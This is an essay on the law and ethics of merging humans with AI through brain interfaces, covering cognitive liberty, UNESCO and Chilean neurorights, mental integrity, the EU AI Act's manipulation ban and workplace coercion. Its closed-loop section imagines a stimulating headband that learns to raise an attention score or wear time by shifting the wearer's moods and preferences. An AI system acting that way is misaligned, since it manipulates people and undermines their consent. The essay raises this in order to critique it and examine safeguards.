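Nearly everyone accepts the first premise for books, meditation and coffee. The law is far less permissive about drugs, which Bublitz, in *Novel Neurorights*, calls the most common method of mental enhancement and says are already largely regulated by three international treaties. Chile's drug legislation makes no provision for healthy people who want to take "smart drugs", according to Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023) in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*. Supporters of merger can argue that such laws are wrong, as Boire and Sententia did. But the premise then becomes a proposal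 for legal reform, and a government that restricted brain interfaces would only be treating them as it already treats enhancement drugs.

The first premise also covers only the person's own mind. When the worker's agents edit a company's files or write to its customers, they act outside that mind, so a state could limit what they do without interfering with it. Cognitive liberty might therefore protect the connection to the worker's brain but not the hundred agents connected to it.

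The second premise is harder to defend. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancements, which change how a person functions, from tools such as calculators, which give the right answer without making the user better at arithmetic. They count controlling a device by thought as an ability that people don't normally have, so for them even a headband that only reads brain signals might be an enhancement. Still, most of what the headband offers resembles the calculator, because the agents relabel the plot without making the worker any better at making plots.

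A supporter could reply with the extended mind thesis, the view that something a person constantly relies on, such as a notebook, can be part of their mind. An AI that someone consulted all day would then be part of their mind, and connecting to it would be self-alteration in a strong sense. But a company would still own the AI. If the AI is part of the worker's mind, the company alters that mind with every update to the model and would need the worker's consent each time. The company can't defend the sale as an exercise of the customer's cognitive liberty and then change the model as it likes.

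A company's involvement doesn't by itself defeat the premise. People alter their minds with the help of teachers and therapists, and nobody thinks less of their choice. But a good therapist works towards something the patient wants, while Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. They suggest certifying such advisers and making them justify each recommendation in detail, though they admit that advisers capable of this may be hard to build.

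A reasonable test of self-alteration is whether the person can find out what is changing, refuse later changes and undo earlier ones. A worker who ran a fixed version of a model on their own computer could come close to passing. A worker connected to a company's servers, where the model may change overnight, would decide only whether to subscribe, leaving later changes to the company. *Cognitive liberty and the psychedelic humanities* reports a complaint that libertarian thinking has reduced autonomy to "consumer sovereignty". The same complaint would be fair if a right to augment amounted to choosing a subscription.

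Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to bans. A state could still test implants for safety, license surgeons and make companies pay for the damage their devices cause. The argument seems strong enough to defeat a blanket ban on adults using removable interfaces they control. It gives much weaker support to a permanent link with an AI that someone else runs.

### Whether states must provide interfaces

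Keeping the state from interfering would help only people who can afford an interface. Yuste's list includes a right to fair access to mental augmentation, which seems to promise more. Bublitz asks whether this right means providing access, making access equal, or both. A state could make access equal by banning interfaces for everyone. Providing access to 100 million adults would cost $100 billion a year if a headband and its AI cost $1,000 a year for each person.

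Bublitz doubts that countries could agree on a rule that made augmentation easier to get, since people reasonably disagree about nature, the sanctity of the body and the importance of the self. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini point out that the proposed right doesn't exclude drugs, so a state that owed its citizens brain interfaces might also owe them modafinil. They want legislators to state explicitly whether the right covers drugs, and cite a British proposal that leaves them out.

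*A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* raises a more basic objection, that the right to augmentation would undermine another right on the same list. If the state promoted augmentation, new standards at work and in education would pressure people to accept it against their wishes, and their consent would no longer be free. This objection is stronger against a right that promotes augmentation than against a rule that only stops sellers from discriminating between customers.

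The most plausible legal basis for a state duty to provide augmentation is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. States must work towards that right as their resources allow, so they may set priorities, and patients have a stronger claim than healthy people. Neither the draft nor the adopted version of UNESCO's text on neurotechnology entitles a healthy worker to an augmentation device. The draft directed resources to prevention, treatment and assistance "rather than consumer-driven or commercial applications". The adopted version, according to the summary from UNESCO's national commissions, calls for equitable access to evidence-based and reliable neurotechnology, with particular attention to health and the common good.

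That could change if people came to need an interface for ordinary life, as they now need literacy. Today's headbands are slower than a keyboard and nowhere near that necessary. A state that met such a duty by connecting its citizens to a foreign company's AI would also make them dependent on that company. The first draft warned against "technological colonialism". Zhukoff (2026) points out in *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* that the adopted text omits that language.

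### Fins's criticism of Chile

Chile's amendment limits what others may do to a person's brain but doesn't entitle anyone to a device, and the American physician and ethicist Joseph Fins has criticised it for this. In Zhukoff's account, Fins's argument is strongest for patients with cognitive-motor dissociation, who are conscious but cannot show it by moving. Doctors can easily miss their consciousness at the bedside, though brain recordings can reveal it. Because these patients can't agree to be recorded, a right that only prohibits interference could leave them undiscovered and without the implant that might let them speak. Fins thinks this could conflict with the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

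One reply is that the amendment doesn't prohibit such uses. It leaves the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" to ordinary legislation, which could let a relative or a court consent for the patient. According to *Neurorights in the Constitution* (Ruiz, Valera and colleagues, 2024), the bill meant to supply those details also recognises a freedom to use neurotechnology within the limits of the law. Companies would have to register each device with the public health institute, which could restrict or ban uses that, for example, influence people's conduct without consent or harm the developing brains of children and young adults. But the bill has stalled, and Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini found no article in it on access to enhancement.

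Ruiz and colleagues, who took part in the Chilean discussions, have evidence that makes Fins's fear more credible. A protective 2012 Chilean law barred people with psychological or intellectual disabilities from research if they couldn't express their wishes. Registered trials on depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's then fell dramatically. Ruiz and colleagues worry that the neurorights bill could have the same effect on BCIs, and could even keep a fully paralysed patient from getting a device they need to communicate. The comparison is indirect, because the earlier law covered research in general. A better-drafted consent rule could also avoid the problem.

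Another reply is that access to devices belongs in other laws, not in a clause about the brain. *A Situated Approach to Neurorights Legislation in Chile* (2025) argues that Chile can protect the mind without creating new fundamental rights. On that approach, health and disability law could give patients their devices, and the amendment's failure to mention access would do little harm. Zhukoff reads the amendment more as a claim of state authority over foreign technology companies than as an expansion of personal autonomy, which may explain the omission but wouldn't help patients get devices.

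Fins's criticism offers little support for merging humans with AI. It shows that people who cannot communicate may need more than protection from interference, but a healthy worker who wants to reach an AI agent faster can already talk to it.

### UNESCO on enhancement and children

UNESCO's Recommendation doesn't tell states to ban enhancement for adults. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, states should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use it and any use that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. They should also develop guidance on which applications are acceptable, which are prohibited and which need strict conditions and oversight. Under paragraph 156, as the national commissions summarize it, enhancement policies should not worsen social inequalities, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

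The 2024 draft was milder than the adopted text. Its one-paragraph section on enhancement asked states to avoid inequality and discrimination, address risks such as irreversibility, and respect human rights. Unofficial comments from Bulgaria (2024) called for much more on enhancement and a clearer line between it and medical use. They also objected that the draft's hopeful language about "human flourishing" came close to transhumanism. These comments may or may not be why the adopted text is firmer.

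"Identity" could be the most important word in the Recommendation for proposals to merge humans with AI. A merger is supposed to make a person and an AI into one agent, so a strict official could decide that it undermines identity and belongs on the list of forbidden uses. A more liberal official could answer that people who choose to change themselves, as religious converts do, keep their identity. The Recommendation leaves that decision to the states that write the guidance.

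The provisions on children are stricter. The national commissions' summary cites paragraph 118 for the rule that children "with full health and cognitive function" should not be given neurotechnology just to make them perform better. Acceptable uses include medical and therapeutic ones, and other well-justified and scientifically proven uses that serve the child's best interests, such as helping disabled children take part in sport or assisting students with learning difficulties. Children should be able to express their views and decide without pressure from schools or other children. States should also set up oversight of neurotechnology in schools to check for dependency and loss of skills.

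All this depends on the line between therapy and enhancement, which Bulgaria had found unclear in the draft. Erler and Müller think some interventions are both. A vaccine, for example, protects health by giving people an immunity they wouldn't normally have. The meaning of "full cognitive function" may also change over time. If most adults used interfaces to remember more, doctors might start to regard an ordinary memory as a deficit, and the exception for treatment could gradually cover most of the cases the rule was meant for.

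### Joining, leaving and choosing for a child

Cognitive liberty supports the wish of an adult who understands the risks to connect to an AI, but a permanent link is harder to justify. Under the Recommendation, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, so a promise never to disconnect would give up the freedom that justified connecting. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery.

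The adult could object that people already make irreversible choices, such as sterilisation. But a permanent link would give the company that runs the AI continuing influence over the person, which a clinic doesn't have after a sterilisation. So a state could reasonably allow an implant that surgeons can't safely remove, but refuse to enforce any contract that requires the user to keep it switched on.

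Someone who has been connected for ten years and wants to leave has, on paper, the strongest case of all, because leaving is a form of refusal, which every version of cognitive liberty protects. The Recommendation also calls for simple opt-out features in devices such as smart earbuds with neural sensors. The 2024 draft specifically asked for hardware controls that would let users disable the neural functions while the rest of the device kept working.

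An off switch may be of little use to someone who has relied on an AI for ten years. They may have stopped practising skills that the AI took over and stored half their working notes in a form that only the AI can search. If the device is an implant, removing it means another operation. Stopping suddenly could be worse than continuing, so they might need a gradual withdrawal, some retraining, their data in a usable format and a surgeon. The right to refuse began as a demand to be left alone, but it would then require others to provide the same kind of positive help that Fins wanted for patients.

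The fairest arrangement would probably be to make companies pay for withdrawal in advance, through a fund or insurance, since they profit from the dependence and may no longer exist when a customer wants to leave. When a company fails, it also disconnects customers who wanted to stay. A right to disconnect doesn't help these customers, who would need a claim to continued service, or at least access to the software so that someone else could maintain it.

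A parent who wants a link for a healthy eight-year-old can't rely on the argument for merger, because its first premise is about altering one's own mind. Parents do shape their children's minds through schools, religion and piano lessons, and the law gives them wide discretion. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so adults should not close off choices that children could later make for themselves. An implant that an AI company controls would close off the choice to grow up without one.

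The parent can reasonably answer that waiting may close off options too. Deaf children who receive cochlear implants early generally learn to understand speech better than those who receive them late, and an AI link might likewise work best in a brain that grew up with it. If so, a child who waited until eighteen would lose some of the benefit. But nobody yet knows whether AI links work this way, or how they would affect a developing brain in the long term. While both remain uncertain, UNESCO's rule against optimising healthy children seems right. The same rule would allow a headband that helped a dyslexic child read, provided that the evidence was good and the child could take it off.

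## Mental integrity when an AI can write to the brain

People who are free to alter their own minds also need protection against alteration by others. Mental integrity is the interest in not having one's brain activity or mental states altered without consent. Psychological continuity is the interest in remaining recognisably the same person over time. Both differ from mental privacy, which concerns information. A device that stimulated the worker's brain could violate mental integrity even if it recorded nothing.

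A single pulse that made a worker drop a cup would interfere with mental integrity without changing the worker's character. Thousands of tiny adjustments could turn a restless worker into a contented one, even if no single adjustment did noticeable harm. The right to psychological continuity is meant for the second kind of case. Ienca and Andorno treat this right as a special case of the right to identity, which the European Court of Human Rights developed from the right to private life.

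Writers disagree about what violates mental integrity. For Ienca and Andorno, a violation requires harm. *On Neurorights* quotes Lavazza, who defines mental integrity as people's "mastery" of their mental states and brain data, so that nobody may read, spread or alter them without consent in order to condition the person. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* groups this with other definitions based on control. One comes from a draft in which the UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee saw grounds for prohibiting unsolicited stimulation, even in medicine. An AI that made someone calmer without asking would violate mental integrity under the definitions based on control, but perhaps not under Ienca and Andorno's.

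The EU Charter and the UN disability convention both protect mental integrity by name, but *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* points out that neither defines it and that courts haven't clearly established its scope.

### Why merger needs writing

With a headband that only reads brain signals, the worker and the AI remain separate. The band sends the worker's requests to the AI, but the worker still has to see or hear the results and judge them like any other document. For the two to work as one agent, the AI's memories and conclusions would have to reach the brain directly, as they do in Bashkansky's 2035 scene. Mental integrity therefore becomes a serious issue when merger does more than give the worker a faster way to enter requests.

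The most striking evidence that writing to the brain can control behaviour comes from mice. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues in Yuste's laboratory studied mice trained to lick when they saw a particular pattern. They used optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons to respond to light. They first recorded which neurons fired together when a mouse saw the pattern, then used a statistical model of the neurons' connections to identify "pattern completion" neurons, which can set off the rest of the group. Activating the right group with a laser while the pattern was on display improved the mice's performance, and disrupting the group worsened it. Activating just two pattern completion neurons, with no pattern on display, could make a mouse lick.

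*Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* quotes Yuste's later remark about a mouse, "We manipulated it like a puppet", and says the mice couldn't tell the false images from reality. The experiment is better evidence that the mice's behaviour was manipulated than that they saw false images, because a mouse that licks might have seen the pattern or might only have felt the urge to lick. More recent work with mice comes closer to showing that light can write something like a visual signal. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, researchers trained a decoder only on brain responses to real images, and it could then classify patterns that they had produced with light alone.

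None of this could be used on workers yet, because the method requires genetically modified neurons and optical access to the brain. Carrillo-Reid told the Columbia Data Science Institute that it was still far from use as a treatment. Ultrasound may be more relevant to headbands, since it passes through the skull and needs no genetic modification. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* describes an experiment in which scientists used ultrasound to push macaques towards one of two targets. Influencing that choice is still far from giving someone a new belief.

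### What deep brain stimulation does to people

Deep brain stimulation is the best source of human evidence, because patients live with it for years. It is much cruder than the mouse experiment, since each electrode affects all the tissue around it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have become hypersexual after treatment and others more apathetic, according to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020). Yuste and Goering mention a man with a stimulator for depression who said something he later thought inappropriate. He wondered whether the device, his illness or something deeper in himself was responsible.

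It is hard to tell how common such changes are, or whether stimulation causes them. Parkinson's itself changes people, patients often reduce their medication after surgery, and regaining movement can strain a marriage. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the research's general limits. A ten-year review of the ethics literature, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, included 77 publications, only two of which reported original quantitative data. Ten were interview studies, and the other 65 were reviews, commentaries and the like.

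Gilbert and colleagues concluded that ethicists had been making claims about personality change without enough evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, partly agree, but doubt that the trials Gilbert's group wants could show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. Switching stimulators on and off without telling patients could reveal a mania that starts within hours, but would probably miss a shift in values over five years. Slow changes like this matter most for merger, and good evidence about them is the hardest to get.

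Change can also be the purpose of the treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that suppressing unwanted thoughts may let people with the disorder act more in line with their own desires. A patient may therefore come out of treatment a different person and have no complaint, so what the patient agreed to matters more than how much the patient changed.

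### The closed loop

A conventional stimulator follows settings that a doctor has chosen. A closed-loop system adjusts itself by repeating four steps:

1. It records brain activity and estimates the person's current state.
2. It predicts how the brain would respond to each available stimulation, including none.
3. It delivers the stimulation with the best predicted result.
4. It records again, compares the result with the prediction and updates its model.

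Suppose a future headband is designed to keep a worker's attention score high. The score is 40 out of 100, and the band's model predicts that it will rise to 45 with no stimulation, 55 with pulse A and 60 with pulse B. The band delivers B, but the score only reaches 52. If the system corrects half of each error, its prediction for B falls from 60 to 56. The next time the worker is in the same state, the band delivers B again, the score reaches 52 again, and the prediction falls to 54. This is below the 55 predicted for A, so the band switches to A.

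Nobody has to know why A works. It might make the task more interesting, or the worker more anxious about deadlines or less interested in lunch. Any of these effects would raise the attention score, and the system has no information to tell them apart.

Medicine already uses simpler versions of AI that can write to the brain. Machine learning can time stimulation and adjust its intensity, frequency and pattern for each patient, according to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*. In interviews for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers raised unwanted effects on personality and identity. One contrasted the technology with a heart pacemaker, which helps a person do more but affects who they are only indirectly, if at all.

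Reducing a tremor is a fairly safe target because doctor and patient both want it. Commercial targets are riskier. If a company rewarded its system for the number of hours people wore the band, the system would learn to favour whatever stimulation made them want to keep it on. This could happen without any engineer intending it, just as a video feed can keep people up at night without anyone having planned that.

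### When consent changes along with the person

In January, the worker agrees to stimulation that improves concentration. By June the system has found that the worker concentrates better when less irritated by colleagues, and by December the worker no longer minds working in the evenings. The company then asks the worker whether to continue the stimulation, and the worker says yes.

That answer is weak evidence that the worker benefits, because the system helped to form the preferences behind it. Asking every month wouldn't solve this, since each answer would come after more stimulation. The January consent doesn't cover the change either, because the worker agreed only to get help concentrating, and neither the worker nor the company knew then what the system would learn to do. *Consent in flux* calls this the diachronic consent problem, meaning that consent given at one time has to cover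 a person whom the device later changes.

It would be a mistake to ignore everything people say after stimulation, because someone who has recovered from a severe compulsion and wants to keep the implant may be judging better than before. But researchers in the adaptive stimulation study also worried about patients who don't recognise that their mental state is harming them, and it can be hard for an observer to tell these two kinds of patient apart.

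One way to check is to switch the device off and ask again. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's who was manic with his stimulator on, and mentally competent but severely disabled with it off. His doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. This was a better basis for consent than his opinion while manic, though the misery of being unable to move must have influenced him too.

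The method works only if the effects wear off. If a year of stimulation has changed the worker's habits, switching off the band for a weekend won't return them to how they were when they signed the form. Removing an implant can also do damage. *Consent in flux* cites Cassinadri and Ienca, who argue that removing a BCI against the user's will violates mental integrity and psychological continuity, because the device has become part of how that person thinks.

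Some protections would have to be in place before stimulation begins. The worker could limit which moods and preferences the system may influence, and choose a friend who can pause it. The company could be barred from rewarding the system when the worker keeps using it. An ethics committee might require these terms in a medical trial, but no equivalent body reviews consumer headbands.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

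The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments from the European Parliament led to a wider ban. Under Article 5(1)(a), as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it down, a practice is illegal only if all of these are true:

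1. Someone placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deployed subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect was to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they took a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
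4. This caused someone significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. The worker wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. The Commission's guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves, a description that fits the closed loop well.

The worker, like anyone else, could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can investigate and fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The worker would have to claim compensation under other law, such as product liability.

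The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act's articles, says "machine-brain interfaces" could make manipulation easier by allowing more control over the stimuli people receive. Brain stimulation is an odd fit for the word "subliminal", because a hidden image still passes through the senses, whereas stimulation can change brain activity without any perception. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* concludes that "subliminal" is nevertheless the best fit, since stimulation can work below awareness. A company's defence that the worker knew the band could stimulate looks weak, because the question under the guidelines is whether the person was unaware of the influence, how it worked or its effects, and the recital includes techniques that people notice but can't resist.

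A system that only reads brain activity should fall outside the ban, because it doesn't alter behaviour. The guidelines make this less clear by giving the example of a game whose headgear secretly trains a player's brain to reveal bank details. Most of the harm in that example comes from extracting information, though the secret training could count as manipulation.

Harm is likely to be the hardest element to prove. A worker who loses savings or becomes severely depressed could meet it, and the recital says harms may accumulate over time. But if the worker has become cheerful, well paid and fond of the headband, the system may have changed who the worker is without causing what an authority would call significant harm. The Act therefore comes closer to Ienca and Andorno's version of mental integrity than to Lavazza's. The ban doesn't affect lawful medical treatment, and the Act excludes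 military systems, as well as research done before a product reaches the market. The guidelines aren't binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so the EU's Court of Justice could read any of these elements differently.

### Vermont's lost rule

As introduced, Vermont's H.814 dealt with the problem more directly. It defined conscious decision making as "a deliberate decision with awareness and intention". It would have barred manufacturers from letting a BCI bypass such decisions without written consent to "each and every category of action" the device performed. The penalty would have been up to $10,000 per violation.

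This might have covered even the reading headband. When an agent updates a plot because the worker briefly thought about lunch, the worker hasn't made a deliberate decision. The maker would have needed a signature for that kind of action, which would have made auto-send much less attractive.

The bill also defined a "consciousness bypass" as manipulating brain activity with electrical or optical stimuli without the person's conscious awareness, and declared that consent obtained this way was not informed consent. This directly addresses the case of the worker who says yes in December. But the definition left out ultrasound, the method used on the macaques, and left unclear whether a person had to be aware of the stimulation itself or of its effects on them.

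Legislators removed all of this before the House passed the bill. The enacted version still recognises a right to protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality". This is close to a right to psychological continuity, but it is unenforceable, like the act's other rights.

### From data to infrastructure

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took a different approach in a statement of 8 September 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* focuses on "neuro-AI infrastructures" rather than individual data. These infrastructures include devices, models, cloud services and business practices. The group argues that they differ from ordinary digital systems because they could infer hidden mental states and shape thinking through continuous feedback. It acknowledges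 that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed.

The wider view suits closed-loop stimulation because a company could keep every recording secure and still change how thousands of people feel by updating the model that chooses their stimulation. Data protection law would give a regulator little reason to examine that update, but an infrastructure rule could require the company to test it before release and disclose what the system rewards.

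The group's five recommendations, listed in ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), are non-binding and more general than that. They include stronger protection for neural data and inferences from it, safeguards against disproportionate control where others use such data in consequential contexts, and a review of whether EU law adequately covers neuro-AI systems. The review may be the most useful, since it could show whether the AI Act's harm requirement leaves slow, pleasant manipulation legal.

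### Whether the original person would survive

The law on mental integrity mostly concerns changes that people haven't agreed to, but the philosopher Susan Schneider's objection applies even to a merger that someone wants. Her book *Artificial You* opens in 2045 at a "Center for Mind Design", where customers can buy upgrades such as "Human Calculator" and "Hive Mind" (Library of Congress, 2025). She asks at what point the upgraded customer would no longer be the person who walked in. In a *Financial Times* essay, she warned that "there will be a point at which you end your life" (quoted in Futurism's *Scientist*).

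Schneider's argument depends on what a person is. If a person is a living brain, replacing enough of it with chips would end that person, even if the chips produced the same behaviour. If a person is a pattern of memories and character traits, the brain tissue matters less, but a large enough upgrade could destroy the pattern. Chips also may not be able to support consciousness at all, in which case the replacement might talk like the customer while experiencing nothing. She isn't against enhancement as such. She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she suspects people will eventually find out whether microchips can be conscious.

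The best reply is that people already survive large changes if the changes are gradual. An eighty-year-old may share few memories, beliefs or tastes with the eight-year-old they once were, yet nobody thinks the child died. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained this kind of survival through overlapping chains of psychological connections. A person is strongly connected to who they were the day before, even when the two ends of the chain have little in common. A merger with AI spread over thirty years could preserve such a chain.

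But gradual change guarantees only that each stage closely resembles the one before it. Suppose 1% of what remains of someone's original character is replaced each month. From one month to the next, 99% of it survives, but after ten years only 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, is left. Dementia is gradual too, and families sometimes feel that they have lost the person before the body dies. So the reply shows that a person can survive slow change, but not that they always will.

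Growing up seems to differ from dementia partly in how a person comes to change. People who change their politics after years of argument can usually say what persuaded them, and they could have rejected the arguments. A worker has no such reasons to give if their tastes drift because a closed-loop system selected a brain-stimulation pulse that raised a score.

Schneider's objection is therefore strongest against replacing the brain and hardly applies to a headband that only reads brain activity. Implants that write to an intact brain fall in between, and their risk depends on how much they change and whether the changes can be undone. Schneider may be wrong that the original person ends at a single point, because a gradual change might produce a different person without any such point.

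Some people might accept that outcome. Schneider notes in Nautilus that people who don't believe in a lasting self could still want to enhance themselves, because they would value a more intelligent successor. But Musk proposes merging with AI as a way for people alive now to keep a say in their future, and a successor with different goals wouldn't give them that.

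## Coercion, from orders to competitive pressure

A right to refuse a brain interface does little to protect people who would lose too much by refusing. A worker who turned one down might be fined, lose their job, miss a bonus or simply fall behind colleagues who accepted. Which of these counts as coercion depends on what the worker's situation would have been, or should have been, if no one had asked them to use the interface.

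### Threats, offers and warnings

Robert Nozick gave the standard analysis in his essay *Coercion* (1969). People coerce someone when they threaten to make that person worse off for not complying, and the person complies because of the threat. Nozick measured "worse off" against the normal and morally expected course of events. A robber who demands "your money or your life" proposes to leave the victim worse off than if they had never met, whereas a baker who refuses to give bread away leaves the customer no worse off. Nozick's difficult case is a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip the next beating if he does an unpleasant task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what the owner owes him, which is never to beat him at all.

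Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline and uses a two-part test, under which a proposal is coercive only if the person has no acceptable alternative and whoever makes the proposal is wrong to make it. Someone with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, but a surgeon who offers to operate isn't coercing them, and their consent is valid.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells the staff that the firm will close if they form a union. This is a warning if higher wages would bankrupt the firm, but a threat if the employer would close a healthy firm to punish the staff.

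| Who pushes the worker to connect | What refusing brings | Threat or offer? |
|---|---|---|
| A state that orders it | A fine or prison | Threat |
| An army | Punishment for disobedience | Threat, unless the soldier's duty covers it |
| An employer that requires it | Dismissal | Threat, if the worker is entitled to keep the job without it |
| An employer that pays extra for it | Ordinary pay | Offer, while ordinary pay stays what it would have been |
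| A market in which most people are connected | No work | Neither, since nobody makes a proposal |

The law is strictest where somebody gives an order, and it thins out towards the bottom of the table.

### Orders from the state

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants states to prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the administration of justice. His report to the General Assembly, A/81/351, is dated 27 August 2026, and the UN human rights official Claudia Fuentes Julio presented it on 15 October, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) explains that the ban would cover brain-based lie detection, decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories, and stimulation that changes brain activity. Guterres also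 wants states to forbid the use of neurotechnology for social control, but none of his ten recommendations is binding on governments.

Indian police have used an EEG test on suspects since the 2000s. The suspect wears a headset and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for signs that they experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing people to take a related brain-wave test violates their right against self-incrimination. Suspects can still consent before a magistrate, and some ask for the test to try to clear their names.

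Suspects may feel pressure to take even a voluntary test. If most innocent suspects volunteered, police might start to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Guterres wants courts to hold any claimed consent to the highest standard of evidence, because justice settings are inherently coercive.

Guterres's proposed ban on coercion applies only within the justice system, so it wouldn't help a worker whose employer insisted on a headband. The worker's recordings could still reach a courtroom, since the report warns that governments may obtain neural data from consumer devices or introduce it as evidence. He would exclude data that authorities obtained through torture or by violating freedom of thought. Recordings that a worker had willingly made at a desk might escape that exclusion, though they would still need independent scientific review.

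The nearest thing to a general rule is a sentence in the UN Human Rights Council's *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote. It emphasises that all neurotechnological interventions on people should require consent that is, among other things, free, "real" and revocable at any time. The sentence appears only in the preamble, while the operative part asks the Council's Advisory Committee to draft guidelines for the sixty-fourth session, which should fall in early 2027.

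A government that accepted the argument for merger might want to order everyone to connect, arguing that humanity needs enough connected people to control AI. Compulsory vaccination is the obvious precedent. In *Vavřička v. Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a fine on a father who had refused routine vaccinations for his children. The court treated compulsory vaccination as an interference with private life, which a state may justify by protecting public health. An interface that exposed or altered thoughts would also interfere with freedom of thought, and a state may not justify that interference in this way.

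### Soldiers

Soldiers give up some freedom when they enlist, and they can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order. By Wertheimer's test, ordering them to wear a neural interface is coercive if the order goes beyond the duty they took on. A volunteer who trained as a drone operator has arguably agreed to wear unusual headsets, but someone who enlisted to drive trucks is unlikely to have agreed to brain surgery. Conscripts did not agree to any duty.

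In 2003 a federal court stopped the US armed forces from vaccinating soldiers against anthrax without their consent, because regulators had not approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax and the president had not waived the consent requirement. The military made the vaccine compulsory again for many soldiers after regulators approved that use. By analogy, a soldier might have a right to refuse an experimental interface but lose that right once regulators licensed the device.

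The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Peace of mind* (2025) recommends regular legal reviews of military neurotechnology to ensure that it complies with international law. This is milder than the report's other proposals, which include a moratorium on neurotechnology in criminal justice until the Australian Law Reform Commission has held an inquiry. Legal reviews of new weapons mostly concern their effects on enemies and civilians, but reviewers of a neural interface would also have to consider whether the soldier wearing it could refuse.

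Most of the binding rules don't protect soldiers. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and even California's new workplace law, the strictest of the American ones, exempts some defence work.

### Conditions of employment

An employer who says "wear this or lose your job" is threatening the worker only if the worker is entitled to keep the job without wearing it. Few people would say that a hospital coerces its surgeons by making them wash their hands. *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, addresses what workers are entitled to. It suggests that people shouldn't have to give up their privacy to get a job.

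UNESCO's Recommendation sets the same baseline. Under paragraph 124, as UNESCO's national commissions summarise it, neurotechnology at work must be strictly voluntary, each worker must actively opt in, and anyone may opt out at any time. Employers must also consult workers and their collectives beforehand and decide jointly with them. Under the same paragraph, the purpose must be to promote workers' health, well-being, privacy and safety. The headband's purpose is to get more work done, so it would seem to fail this requirement even if every worker volunteered. Paragraphs 125 and 128 would stop the employer from collecting neural data outside working hours, which matters because people forget to take the band off.

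The Australian commission would ban workplace neurotechnology except to deal with the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries. The exception might cover a band that detects when the driver of a mining truck is falling asleep, but it would not cover a band for directing AI agents from a desk, even if the workers wanted it.

California has now made something similar binding law. The governor signed AB 1883, a bill on monitoring employees, on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI-based workplace surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or infer emotional states. The definition of "surveillance tool" covers any device that collects employees' data, communications or biometrics by means other than a person's direct observation. This appears to include a headband that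 an employer hands out and that uses a neural network as its decoder. The change is large because California's privacy act would have let the employer make wearing the headband a condition of the job.

The ban has no exception for workers who consent. It does allow for safety tools, and it exempts aircraft development and defence, space and national security work where a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary. An employer may owe up to $500 for each violation. If each worker counted as one violation, a rich company might accept the penalty as a cost of using the headbands, though the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek injunctions and punitive damages. Legislators removed wording that expressly let employees sue, but the final act still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so courts may have to decide what that means.

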